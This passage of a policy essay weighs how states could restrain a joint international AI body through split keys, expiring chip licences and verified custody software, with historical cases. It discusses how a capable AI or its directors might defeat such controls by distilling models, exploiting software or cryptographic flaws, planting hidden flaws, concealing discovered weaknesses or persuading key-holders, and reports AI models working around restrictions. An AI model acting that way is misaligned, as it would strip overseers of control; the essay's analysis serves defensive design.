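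### How long each refusal would last

The compute estimates use r = 3 and a 100-day training run. The lower figures apply if AI doubles the speed of research or the body accepts a longer run.

| What the states withhold | The body's substitute | How long the refusal lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the weights | A retained copy | No time at all |
| The key to the weights | A distilled student | Days or weeks, for a weaker model |
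| The key to the weights | The same training on all its chips | About 100 days |
| Half the compute | A longer run or better methods | 3 to 8 months |
| 90% of the compute | Better methods, then a longer run | 1 to 2 years |
| New chips | New factories | Many years, but with little effect for the first two or three |

The delays for compute apply only to training. Withholding the key alone is the weakest of these refusals, because one engineer can defeat it by keeping a copy on a memory card. It works much better if the states also let the chips' operating licences expire, because a retained copy, a distilled student model and a retrained model all need chips. The main remaining risk for the members would then be chips that need no licence.

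## Whether capable AI could defeat the cryptography, the hardware or the key-holders

A body that could not replace what its members withheld might try to get past the safeguards instead. Its chance of success would depend on what each safeguard relies on. This table ranks the safeguards roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Safeguard | What it rests on | What a more capable AI could do |
|---|---|---|
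| Splitting a secret, with too few shares to recover it | A mathematical proof | Nothing, by calculation |
| The cipher that encrypts the weights | Decades of failed attempts to break it | Perhaps find a faster attack |
| Public keys and signatures | A few mathematical problems that seem hard | Perhaps solve one of them |
| Custody software and chip logic | Correct design | Find mistakes, or help to remove them |
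| Chips and their enclosures | Correct manufacture and physical strength | Little, without people to handle the hardware |
| Key-holders | The judgement and loyalty of people | Deceive, persuade or pay them |

Custody software here means the programs that store the shares, check requests and release keys.

Only Shamir's proof will hold no matter how capable AI becomes. The founders can't rely on it alone, because the shares protect only a key. An attacker can still target the cipher that uses the key, the server that runs the model or the officials who hold the shares.

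### What AI has found in cryptography

The founders would probably encrypt the weights with AES, a US standard since 2001. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, but AI has so far made little progress against it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the model Claude Mythos Preview found on a weakened version of AES, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it would still need 2^105 chosen messages to be encrypted, far too many to be practical. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger may matter more than the attack itself.

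The same model did much better against HAWK, a newer signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing, it cut the work needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers have since withdrawn it from the standards process.

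Older schemes may be at risk as well as new ones. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so better programming can't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and don't share the weaknesses. That advice suggests the weaknesses are in older public-key methods. The threshold decryption described earlier depends on the same older kind of mathematics.

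#### The post-quantum standards

A few days before that announcement, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, saw the work in advance. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks are already infeasible, though they need vastly less computation.

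Cryptographers worry about how slowly the number of steps in the attack grows with block size. For a lattice built from blocks of size n, the attack takes roughly n^(c × log n) steps, where c depends on the number of blocks. With n = 256 and logarithms to base 2, that is 2^(64c), so if the attack takes more than 2^1000 steps, c is at least about 16. Doubling n to 512 would raise the exponent only from 64c to 81c, whereas the exponent would double if the number of steps grew exponentially with n.

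The standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so the weakness doesn't directly apply to them. But CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. If c fell to 1, the attack would need about 2^64 operations, which a large quantum computer might be able to perform. Anthropic reported no improvement for ordinary computers, and none against lattices without this block structure.

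#### Results that sound like codebreaking

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the number of steps needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Szeider explains in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm still tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables, more than any computer could store. The refutation still has some relevance to cryptography. CIRG mentions new attacks that use it against structured lattices on ordinary computers, although the computation they need grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially.

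OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform, a calculation that many programs use to multiply large numbers, matters less. In November the company proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, the transform takes about n × √(log n) operations, compared with n × log n for the classic method. Even if the full saving were available at n = 4,096, an attack that did nothing but Fourier transforms would become about 3.5 (√12) times faster, which is like shortening a 128-bit key by less than two bits.

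Another October result concerned the elliptic curves in widely used US signature standards. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that the standards derived these curves from "seed" numbers supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA), which some people suspected of choosing them to create a hidden weakness. Anthropic announced that Claude had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. This makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible, but it doesn't break any cryptography, because the seeds were always public. It also doesn't apply to Dual_EC, the random number generator in which the NSA did plant a backdoor. Schneier on Security's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) distinguishes Dual_EC from the curves.

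Shamir's proof holds only if the dealer's numbers are truly random. Numbers seeded from a clock are far easier to guess, because ten years contain only about 315 million seconds, while a 32-byte key has 2^256 possible values. Each state should therefore draw its numbers from physical noise, on a device that it trusts.

#### How schemes are put together

A cryptographic scheme can fail even when the mathematical problem it relies on is sound. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents test published cryptographic designs, then reviewed their findings. Eight didn't work as their designers had claimed, and in each case the flaw was in the construction, not the underlying problem. One was a commitment scheme, the digital version of a sealed envelope, that could be opened to reveal any message.

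If the states used such a scheme when they generated their joint key, their commitments would be worthless even if the underlying mathematics were perfect. Custody would need several unusual protocols like this, and researchers have studied them less closely than AES.

### If the mathematics fails later

A weakness in encryption is worse than one in signatures because it exposes old files. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Encrypted weights would be an obvious target. A model saved in 2028 might be obsolete by the time anyone could read it, but it could still be dangerous.

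An attacker could forge operating licences only after the signature scheme was broken, and the states could then switch to another scheme if the chips allowed it. Sabin reports the NSA's concern that some equipment keeps the same cryptographic protection for its entire working life, and Petrie's main design would do so because its public keys are wired into the chip. The US and British cybersecurity authorities aim to have quantum-resistant encryption in place by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). A chip bought in 2027 with a five-year life would still be running in 2032. Dalrymple would build hardware for post-quantum cryptography into the chips from the beginning, because the owner might need it before the chips wear out.

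CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that each scheme is quick to replace. If two schemes each had a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance that both failed would be 1%. They might not be independent, though, since one very capable AI could look for flaws in both.

The states could also protect the weights without public keys, by splitting the 32-byte key directly and bringing six shares together by hand whenever the body needed it. The protection would then rest on Shamir's proof and an ordinary cipher such as AES, which have the best record in the table, but the states would have to trust the machine that rebuilt the key. This is probably the better choice for a model that must stay locked for decades, because inspecting a machine is easier than predicting what mathematicians or AI models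 will discover in 2040.

### Finding flaws in software and proving there are none

AI is much better at breaking software than at breaking ciphers. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every program its researchers tried, including several major cryptographic libraries. A state's custody software would normally depend on these shared collections of code. The flaws were programmers' mistakes rather than weaknesses in the ciphers.

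Attacks outside the laboratory have been less inventive so far. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. This is less reassuring for a joint AI body than for most organisations, because the attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access, while the body would have models that nobody else had. Anthropic also reported in October that its models had worked around restrictions on real websites during tests and internal use.

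#### The defenders' case

Dalrymple argues that in software, if attackers and defenders both become as capable as possible, "the defender just wins". The defender can use formal verification, in which engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program may and may not do, and then a proof that the code always obeys it. A small program checks every step of the proof. If the proof is complete, no attacker, however intelligent, can find an input that makes the program break the specification.

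The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its original proof, published in 2009, took about 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code. Human experts needed years to write it, which is why few companies did the same.

AI is removing that obstacle. In November 2026, Claude and an Anthropic mathematician completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a proof of that length could cover about 740,000 lines of code. A later version needed only 76,000 lines, which would cover about 3,300 lines of code, so line counts are a rough guide at best. But even 3,300 lines might be enough for a program that only counts approvals and releases a key.

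The software that runs the AI chips is far larger. Dalrymple says that adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them will take a great deal of intellectual work, some of which AI could perhaps do already. Until someone finishes that work, the states could have a perfect program for releasing the key but still depend on imperfect software to protect the weights afterwards.

#### What a proof leaves out

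A formal proof can show that software meets its specification, but the specification itself can be wrong. If it requires six valid signatures but doesn't require them to come from six different states, the program could pass every check and still accept six signatures from one state. Anthropic's lattice papers illustrate the problem. Lean confirmed that the proofs establish the formal statements, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. Members of a joint AI body would need people to compare the custody software's formal specification with the rules it is meant to enforce.

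A proof also assumes that the chip carries out each instruction as its manual says, and someone who tampers with the power supply or the factory can make that assumption false. Dalrymple accepts that his argument does not cover attacks through the supply chain, electromagnetic signals or physical access, and the known attacks on sealed hardware are of this physical kind.

Aarne and Petrie make a similar distinction within the chip. The firmware and logical design of a guarantee processor are good candidates for verification, even if someone else designed them. Physical defences are much less suitable, because designing them is a less established science. An AI system without human helpers would have difficulty exploiting flaws in these defences, since it can't drill into an enclosure. A host state could, and an AI system that had the host's help could tell the state's technicians where to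 look.

### Deceiving or persuading the key-holders

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards the position it argued for were 81% higher than in debates between people.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

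The participants were giving opinions on politics and lost nothing by changing their minds. An official with written instructions and a colleague in the room should be harder to persuade. But the official might deal with the body's AI every day for years, and the models in these experiments are now old.

A threshold magnifies even a moderate effect. In the earlier example, an attacker has a 20% chance of getting each office's share and a 0.3% chance of getting six. If better persuasion raised the odds at each office by 81%, the chance per office would rise by about half, from 20% to 31%, but the chance of getting six shares, and with them the key, would rise about tenfold, from 0.3% to 3.1%.

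The states can limit the AI's influence over the officials who hold the keys with little effort, by preventing direct contact between them. The body could submit requests on a fixed form with no free text, and the nine offices could wait a day before answering, which would also give them time to compare what the body had told each of them.

Bribery and blackmail of key-holders are threats that predate AI. AI Frontiers describes state espionage organisations with more than 1,000 staff, which can spend years recruiting agents at every level of a target. The usual defence is a background check that can take months or years, followed by constant monitoring for unusual behaviour. Labs would find this hard to apply to all their researchers, since by one measure nearly half of the best ones come from China. A state could vet the staff of a key-holding office thoroughly, because the office needs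 only a few people and they don't have to be brilliant engineers.

### When the body has the strongest AI

Dalrymple's argument compares attackers and defenders who are both as capable as possible. The members of a joint AI body might be much less capable than the body itself, which would have the newest model and might well have used it to write the custody software or check it for mistakes.

Suppose the software has ten serious flaws. The members' AI finds each one with a probability of 60%, and the members fix whatever it finds. The body's AI independently finds each flaw with a probability of 90%. For any one flaw, the chance that the members' AI misses it and the body's AI finds it is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that the body's AI finds at least one flaw the members' AI missed is therefore 1 − 0.64^10, or about 99%.

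| Serious flaws at the start | Members find 60% | Members find 95% | Members find 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 37% | 9% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 60% |

Cutting the number of flaws in the software from ten to one helps about as much as raising the share that members find from 60% to 95%. The earlier estimate was that the safeguards might have to keep a director's chance of success below one in ten. With ten flaws, members would need to find 99% of them to meet that limit, which is not realistic with a weaker AI. A small, verified program is more promising because it would leave fewer flaws to find.

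The table assumes that the flaws are accidents. If the body's engineers or its AI had planted a flaw, they would have hidden it well, and a weaker AI might have little chance of finding it. Proofs are most valuable against planted flaws, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. Even when it takes the most capable AI in the world to find a proof, an ordinary computer can check it with a fairly short program. The states could therefore let the body write the custody software, provided they wrote the specification themselves and ran their own proof checkers.

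Cryptography has no equivalent test. If the body's AI found a way to break the states' public key, the director could keep it secret, and the states could not prove the weakness existed until someone else found it. CIRG urges AI companies to report what they have tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The founders could use the treaty to require such reports from the body, but they would be relying on its honesty.

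Even friendly governments can be badly informed. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken their findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that on 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency announced it was "intensively reviewing" claims circulating on social media that someone had broken RSA-2048, a common form of public-key encryption. Washington may have told Berlin more in private, but the announcement reads as if the agency had to investigate rumours. Germany is one of the nine founders in MacAskill's project, where the United States would be the member most likely to hear of such findings first.

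His monopoly would widen the gap further. If nobody outside the project may train a frontier model, the members lose their best independent inspector, a rival company that could check the body's work with an AI of similar strength. They would have only the body's own models, on terms the body controlled, or older models from before the agreement.

### Tools and staff the states would need

The most useful tool would be a private copy of each new model, on sealed chips in the members' own territory. Such copies weaken the split key, but the founders could limit the harm by putting them in a joint review centre, restricting them to security work and requiring several states to approve their use. The copies would close most of the gap in capability, but they would not help much if the model itself were the problem, since it might overlook or conceal its own flaws. Reviewers should therefore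 also use models from other developers, even weaker ones.

The states would also need at least two proof checkers written by different teams, and a way to confirm that the program on the servers is the one they verified. Two states could compile the source code separately and compare fingerprints of the resulting programs. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips, and seL4. Such projects usually have little money, and governments could easily fund them. Aarne and Petrie also expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations independently, as they do with nuclear weapons.

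Qualified reviewers would be harder to find than tools. Anthropic's model needed about a week to produce its attack on weakened AES, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right. They were not experts in cryptography, so specialists might have been quicker. But if each result took two people a month to check, a body that produced one a week would need about eight or nine reviewers for cryptography alone. With machine-checked proofs, reviewers would only have to read the specifications, but that still takes an expert.

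The offices that hold the shares need less expertise but must be staffed around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. With two people on duty at all times, each state would need ten people, or 90 in total for the nine founders. Employing them would cost very little compared with a $20.6 billion cluster.

The main constraint for small members is a shortage of expert reviewers. The United States and the United Kingdom have large agencies with many cryptographers, while New Zealand would struggle to review a guarantee processor alone. It could rely on its Five Eyes partners, but then a mistake or a lie that got past the American reviewers would count as approved by both countries. It would be better to have two or three review centres with different staff, models and checkers, so that the smaller states could at least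 choose which one to believe.

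## Whether states would use their power to withhold

A key or a licence restrains the body only if governments are willing to withhold it in time. A minister who withholds it accepts immediate disadvantages to prevent a harm that may never happen. In William MacAskill's plan, any six of nine founding states can unlock the weights, so one government's refusal has no effect unless three others also refuse.

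### What would make a government hesitate

The most obvious drawback of withholding is losing the body's services. By the time of a serious dispute, hospitals, ministries and companies in the member states would probably rely on the body's models, so a stoppage would hurt voters at home within hours. Those voters would find it much harder to see the harm from a director who was slowly taking control.

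A government that refuses may also face retaliation, whether or not enough others join it. Suppose the body has nine members and stops if four refuse. A stoppage would do a state 1 unit of harm, a takeover would do it 100, and the state sees a 5% chance that a takeover is under way. Stopping the body would then bring it an expected gain of 5 − 1 = 4. But if each of the other eight states has a 20% chance of refusing, there is only about a 15% chance that exactly three will, which is when this state's refusal would decide the outcome. The expected gain from refusing is therefore about 0.6, and a threat of retaliation that would do the state 1 unit of harm is enough to deter it. If it knew that three others had already refused, the threatened harm would have to exceed 4. The founders could make refusal easier by letting states lodge sealed refusals with a trusted office, which would reveal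 them only once there were four.

The retaliation could come from a host state. Nearly all the smaller founders rely on American military protection, but they would not necessarily give in. In 1985 New Zealand refused to admit an American destroyer that might have been carrying nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand the next year, but New Zealand kept its policy.

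Incentives may work better than threats. If exactly four states refuse, the body needs to win back only one of them, perhaps with cheap computing or early access to its next model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a real bargain of this kind, in which the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

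Doubt about the evidence also favours the body. An intelligence service that learned of a plot from a source on the body's staff might not want to show its proof to eight other governments, and they might not act without seeing it. While the governments argued, the body would have more time to prepare a substitute for whatever they might withhold.

Most of the time, the states would have no reason to refuse a request. A weekly licence comes up for renewal 260 times in five years. If one of those requests were dishonest, an official who approved every one without reading it would still be right 99.6% of the time. The states could keep their officials alert by occasionally sending them false requests that they ought to refuse, as airports test X-ray screeners by inserting fake images of weapons.

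### Acting to stop the body or declining to renew

Licences that expire help most when governments are slow. Suppose each of the nine states has a 30% chance of reaching a decision in time, and every state that decides wants to stop the body. If four states must act together to trigger an off-switch, the chance that they stop it is 27%. If each state's chance of deciding in time is 50%, that figure rises to 75%. A licence that six states must actively renew would lapse in both cases, because the undecided states would not sign.

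If the offices sign automatically unless a minister tells them not to, this advantage disappears, and the chances are 27% and 75% again.

A licence that can lapse will occasionally do so by accident. If each office had a 5% chance of missing any given week for an innocent reason, four or more would miss the same week about once in 30 years. Shared causes, such as a public holiday or a network failure, would make this more frequent.

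An expiry date also matters when governments openly disagree, because it requires the body's supporters to find six signatures rather than its critics to find four refusals. The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia, which began in 2014, follow a similar rule and expire every six months unless all member states renew them. Hungary repeatedly used the deadline to bargain, but up to the end of 2025 the governments renewed the sanctions every time. In December 2025, the EU moved the most valuable item, the frozen reserves of Russia's central bank, to a legal basis that needed no six-monthly vote. Members of a joint AI body who found renewals a nuisance would be tempted to avoid them in the same way.

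### Atomic plants and shared missiles

The idea of spreading dangerous facilities among states dates from 1946. That year a committee under Dean Acheson, then the US under secretary of state, published a plan that a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal had drafted with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. It would distribute the plants so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil, and any seizure would warn the others. MacAskill's division of the chips follows much the same logic.

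The Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control of atomic energy was never carried out, so no state had the chance to withhold anything under it. The version the United States presented to the United Nations, the Baruch Plan, added punishments that no state could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

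The United States also began withholding atomic secrets from Britain, its ally, in 1946. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, but an American law passed that August ended the sharing. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested it in 1952. Britain might well have done this anyway, but after the law it had no other way to become a nuclear power. American cooperation resumed in 1958.

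From 1959 to 1963, Britain had 60 American Thor missiles under dual-key control. A British officer's key launched the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so each government could stop the other from using it. Neither government ever had to refuse. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, crews had nearly all the missiles ready to fire, but no order came. Britain also had its own bombers and bombs, so an American refusal would not have disarmed it.

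American control was weaker at some other bases in Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who toured them in 1960, recalled seeing German aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by one American soldier with a rifle. That soldier could have enforced the American veto only by shooting at allies. From 1962 the United States fitted such weapons with coded locks. A bomb would not work without its code, so the veto no longer depended on whether a guard would shoot.

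States will not always pay for a veto. When American cruise missiles came to Britain in the 1980s, the British government could have bought them and had a second key, which would have let it block a launch. It declined and relied on an understanding that the two governments would decide jointly whether to use them.

In the early 1960s, the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 ships with 200 Polaris missiles and crews drawn from several NATO countries. A trial with a mixed crew on an American destroyer went well enough, but the allies could not agree on who would control the weapons. The United States wanted to keep its veto, so the Europeans would have helped pay for missiles they couldn't fire without American consent. France preferred its own force, Britain had little enthusiasm, and President Johnson stopped pushing the plan at the end of 1964.

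### The International Space Station

The space station is a closer match, because each side supplies something the other needs. The Russian part has provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and the American part provides most of the electricity. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, publicly asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended.

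Russia never carried out the threat. A Russian capsule brought an American astronaut home in March 2022, and that autumn the two countries began flying each other's crew members on their spacecraft. In 2023 Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

Still, the Americans now have other ways to raise the station's orbit. In June 2022 a Cygnus cargo craft did it with a five-minute burn, after a first attempt had stopped within seconds. A SpaceX Dragon fired its engines for about twelve and a half minutes in November 2024, and another Dragon arrived in August 2025 with extra engines and fuel to do the same. The war in Ukraine can't be the only reason for these efforts, since Cygnus had performed a shorter test in 2018 and the 2022 craft was already at the station when the invasion began.

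Neither side could abandon the station without endangering its own crew and decades of investment. This kept the two sides cooperating in orbit, but it also suggests that withholding is an unreliable safeguard. The members of a joint AI body would also be its customers, so they might keep authorizing its work through disputes far more serious than the founders had imagined.

### Intelsat and the European rocket

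Intelsat, which MacAskill named as his model, shows how a dominant member can lose control without any member withholding anything. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the satellites. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant some European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could only delay them.

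The Europeans had thought of threatening to build a rival system, but their technology wasn't good enough. The Americans also needed the Europeans, since a global network required ground stations in other countries. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

American control fell because the first agreement was explicitly temporary. In return for quick and favourable terms, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, in which it expected to do less well. The new terms, in force from 1973, capped its vote at 40% and phased out COMSAT's management over the next six years. This is the most encouraging case for founders who favour expiry dates, because a renegotiation that everyone had agreed to in advance shifted power peacefully, and no member had to justify a refusal.

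The new agreement also allowed members to set up separate systems, which the first had not. Europe still needed a way to launch them. In the early 1970s, the United States agreed to launch a French-German communications satellite, Symphonie, only if its owners did not use it commercially. European governments had already spent a decade on an unsuccessful rocket, and the condition strengthened the case for another, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Intelsat faced regional competitors in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

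### The American restriction of June 2026

The most recent test involved frontier AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a first version of its Mythos model to selected organisations so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. After weeks of negotiation, it offered the European Union access in early June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the EU lost the offer within days.

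On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department reportedly acted because of a way around the models' safeguards that gave users unrestricted help with hacking. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within a day it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans and customers who used the models through the large cloud platforms.

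Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government used existing export law but published no criteria. Legal commentators described the move as the first time export controls were used to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights.

The department then lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign staff work on Mythos 5 again and allowed the company to release the model to approved organisations, all American. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, writes that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The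 department also had some influence over OpenAI, which limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request.

In this case, one state acted on companies under its own laws. It did not have to persuade any other government, and it was not restraining a joint AI body. The foreign users were the dependent side and held no key or switch.

Even so, the episode is good evidence that a worried government will cut off a valuable AI service. The government acted on a disputed report, did some harm to its own companies, and needed only one department's letter, which took effect within a day. It could act hastily because the decision was easy to reverse. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, considers the cut-off a knee-jerk response with the only tool available, and thinks a government trying to coerce its allies would choose a less self-destructive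 method. If so, fear about safety moved Washington more readily than a wish for leverage would have, and that fear is the motive a joint body's members would need to withhold their shares.

The order also lasted only 18 days. Leaving a joint AI body's $20.6 billion worth of chips idle for that long would waste about $200 million, not counting its customers' losses. The first users to regain Mythos 5 were on the side that had imposed the restriction. Members of a joint body would face the same temptation to make exceptions for themselves.

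### How Europe responded

On 14 June, the European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

National politicians were blunter. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others who control infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia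 and the United Kingdom.

Researchers disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. One camp called for huge joint investment in European models, while another thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. The EU tried the second course. Its senior digital official went to Washington to join an American-led supply-chain alliance, and his main request was a guarantee of future access to chips and models. Reiners writes that the official came home without one, and that American controls on frontier models have tightened since. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

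Building a substitute is slower. On 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, the Commission published a plan for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software, so the restriction can't have caused it. Nolan notes that the Commission had not settled how to pay for the plan, and that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The seven-country EFAI lab followed in December with a little over €1 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion. They also cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

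A quicker alternative was to download an open model. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which anyone with enough chips can run. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, a task that takes 32 steps to complete. It got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models, tested with their safeguards turned off, averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. A European ministry could therefore get a useful replacement within weeks, but it would be weaker and would come from another country that might stop releasing its models.

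### Does using a dependence end it?

Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the lesson as "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." They compare the June restriction with US control of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, adds an example from his time as acting US commerce secretary. European governments began looking for alternatives to American technology after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of internet traffic in 2013, and later reforms did not restore their trust.

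The cases support a weaker version of the claim, because in several of them the dependent side had started on a substitute already.

| What one side withheld or threatened to withhold | Substitute | First used | Begun earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic secrets, from Britain, 1946 | A British bomb | 1952 | Research only |
| Launches for commercial satellites, early 1970s | The Ariane rocket | 1979 | Yes, with a failed predecessor |
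| Accurate civilian GPS, until 2000 | Galileo | 2016 | No |
| Russian thrust for the space station, 2022 (threat only) | Cygnus and Dragon | 2022 and 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Open models, and later European ones | Weaker ones at once | Yes |

Fear of a cut-off is often enough to make states start work on a substitute, and an actual cut-off makes it easier to find the money and votes to finish it.

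But a dependent partner doesn't always leave. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile that Britain had planned to buy for its bombers. Britain bought American Polaris missiles rather than develop its own, put British warheads on them, and obtained the right to use them on its own if its supreme national interests were at stake. A dependent partner may accept even more dependence if it trusts the terms, which is why Reiners thinks an American guarantee of access could still reassure Europe.

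Members of a joint AI body may be able to use their power to withhold effectively only once. A state that used it in a quarrel over fees would warn the body's leadership to prepare for the next time. If a state saved it for a real emergency, it would be relying on a power it had never tested. The treaty could reduce this problem by scheduling a short shutdown every year. Governments would learn whether their hospitals could manage without the system, and nobody could treat the planned stoppage as a hostile act. But the body would also learn which of its functions failed, which could help it prepare for a real shutdown.

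### Where the comparisons fail

The systems that states shared in these cases could not think or act on their own. A Thor missile could not persuade the officer who held its key, and the space station could not design its own engines. Intelsat's managers had their own interests, but they could not use a satellite to work out how to become independent of the members. To become less dependent, a government or company had to notice its weakness, find money and hire engineers.

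A joint AI body could do much of the work of replacing what a state withheld, and could start before any state refused. Britain needed six years to replace what the Americans withheld, and Galileo's first services came 16 years after the United States stopped degrading GPS. The body might replace a withheld model in days or months. Rivals could see a bomb test or a rocket launch, but members might see no sign that a model had been copied or distilled. The body could also study each government and make each a different offer, which no earlier international organisation could have done nearly as well.

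These differences mostly make refusal less reliable than the historical cases suggest. They also strengthen the argument for permission that expires, because a government that was slow, divided or confused would then stop the body by letting its permission lapse, without having to outwit it.

### The call of September 2026

Governments have begun to discuss an international body for AI, though not one that depends on its members. On 21 September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures (*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, The Jakarta Post, 2026), and the Dutch government published their statement the next day. According to Stanciuc, the leaders asked companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess them. They also asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members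 to consider the supervisory body described earlier, which would convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds.

Stanciuc's account mentions no split key, off-switch or expiring licence. The closest safeguard is the agreed threshold, which would spare governments an argument about when to meet. They would still have to decide what to do when they met, and the proposed body would have no way to stop anyone's chips.

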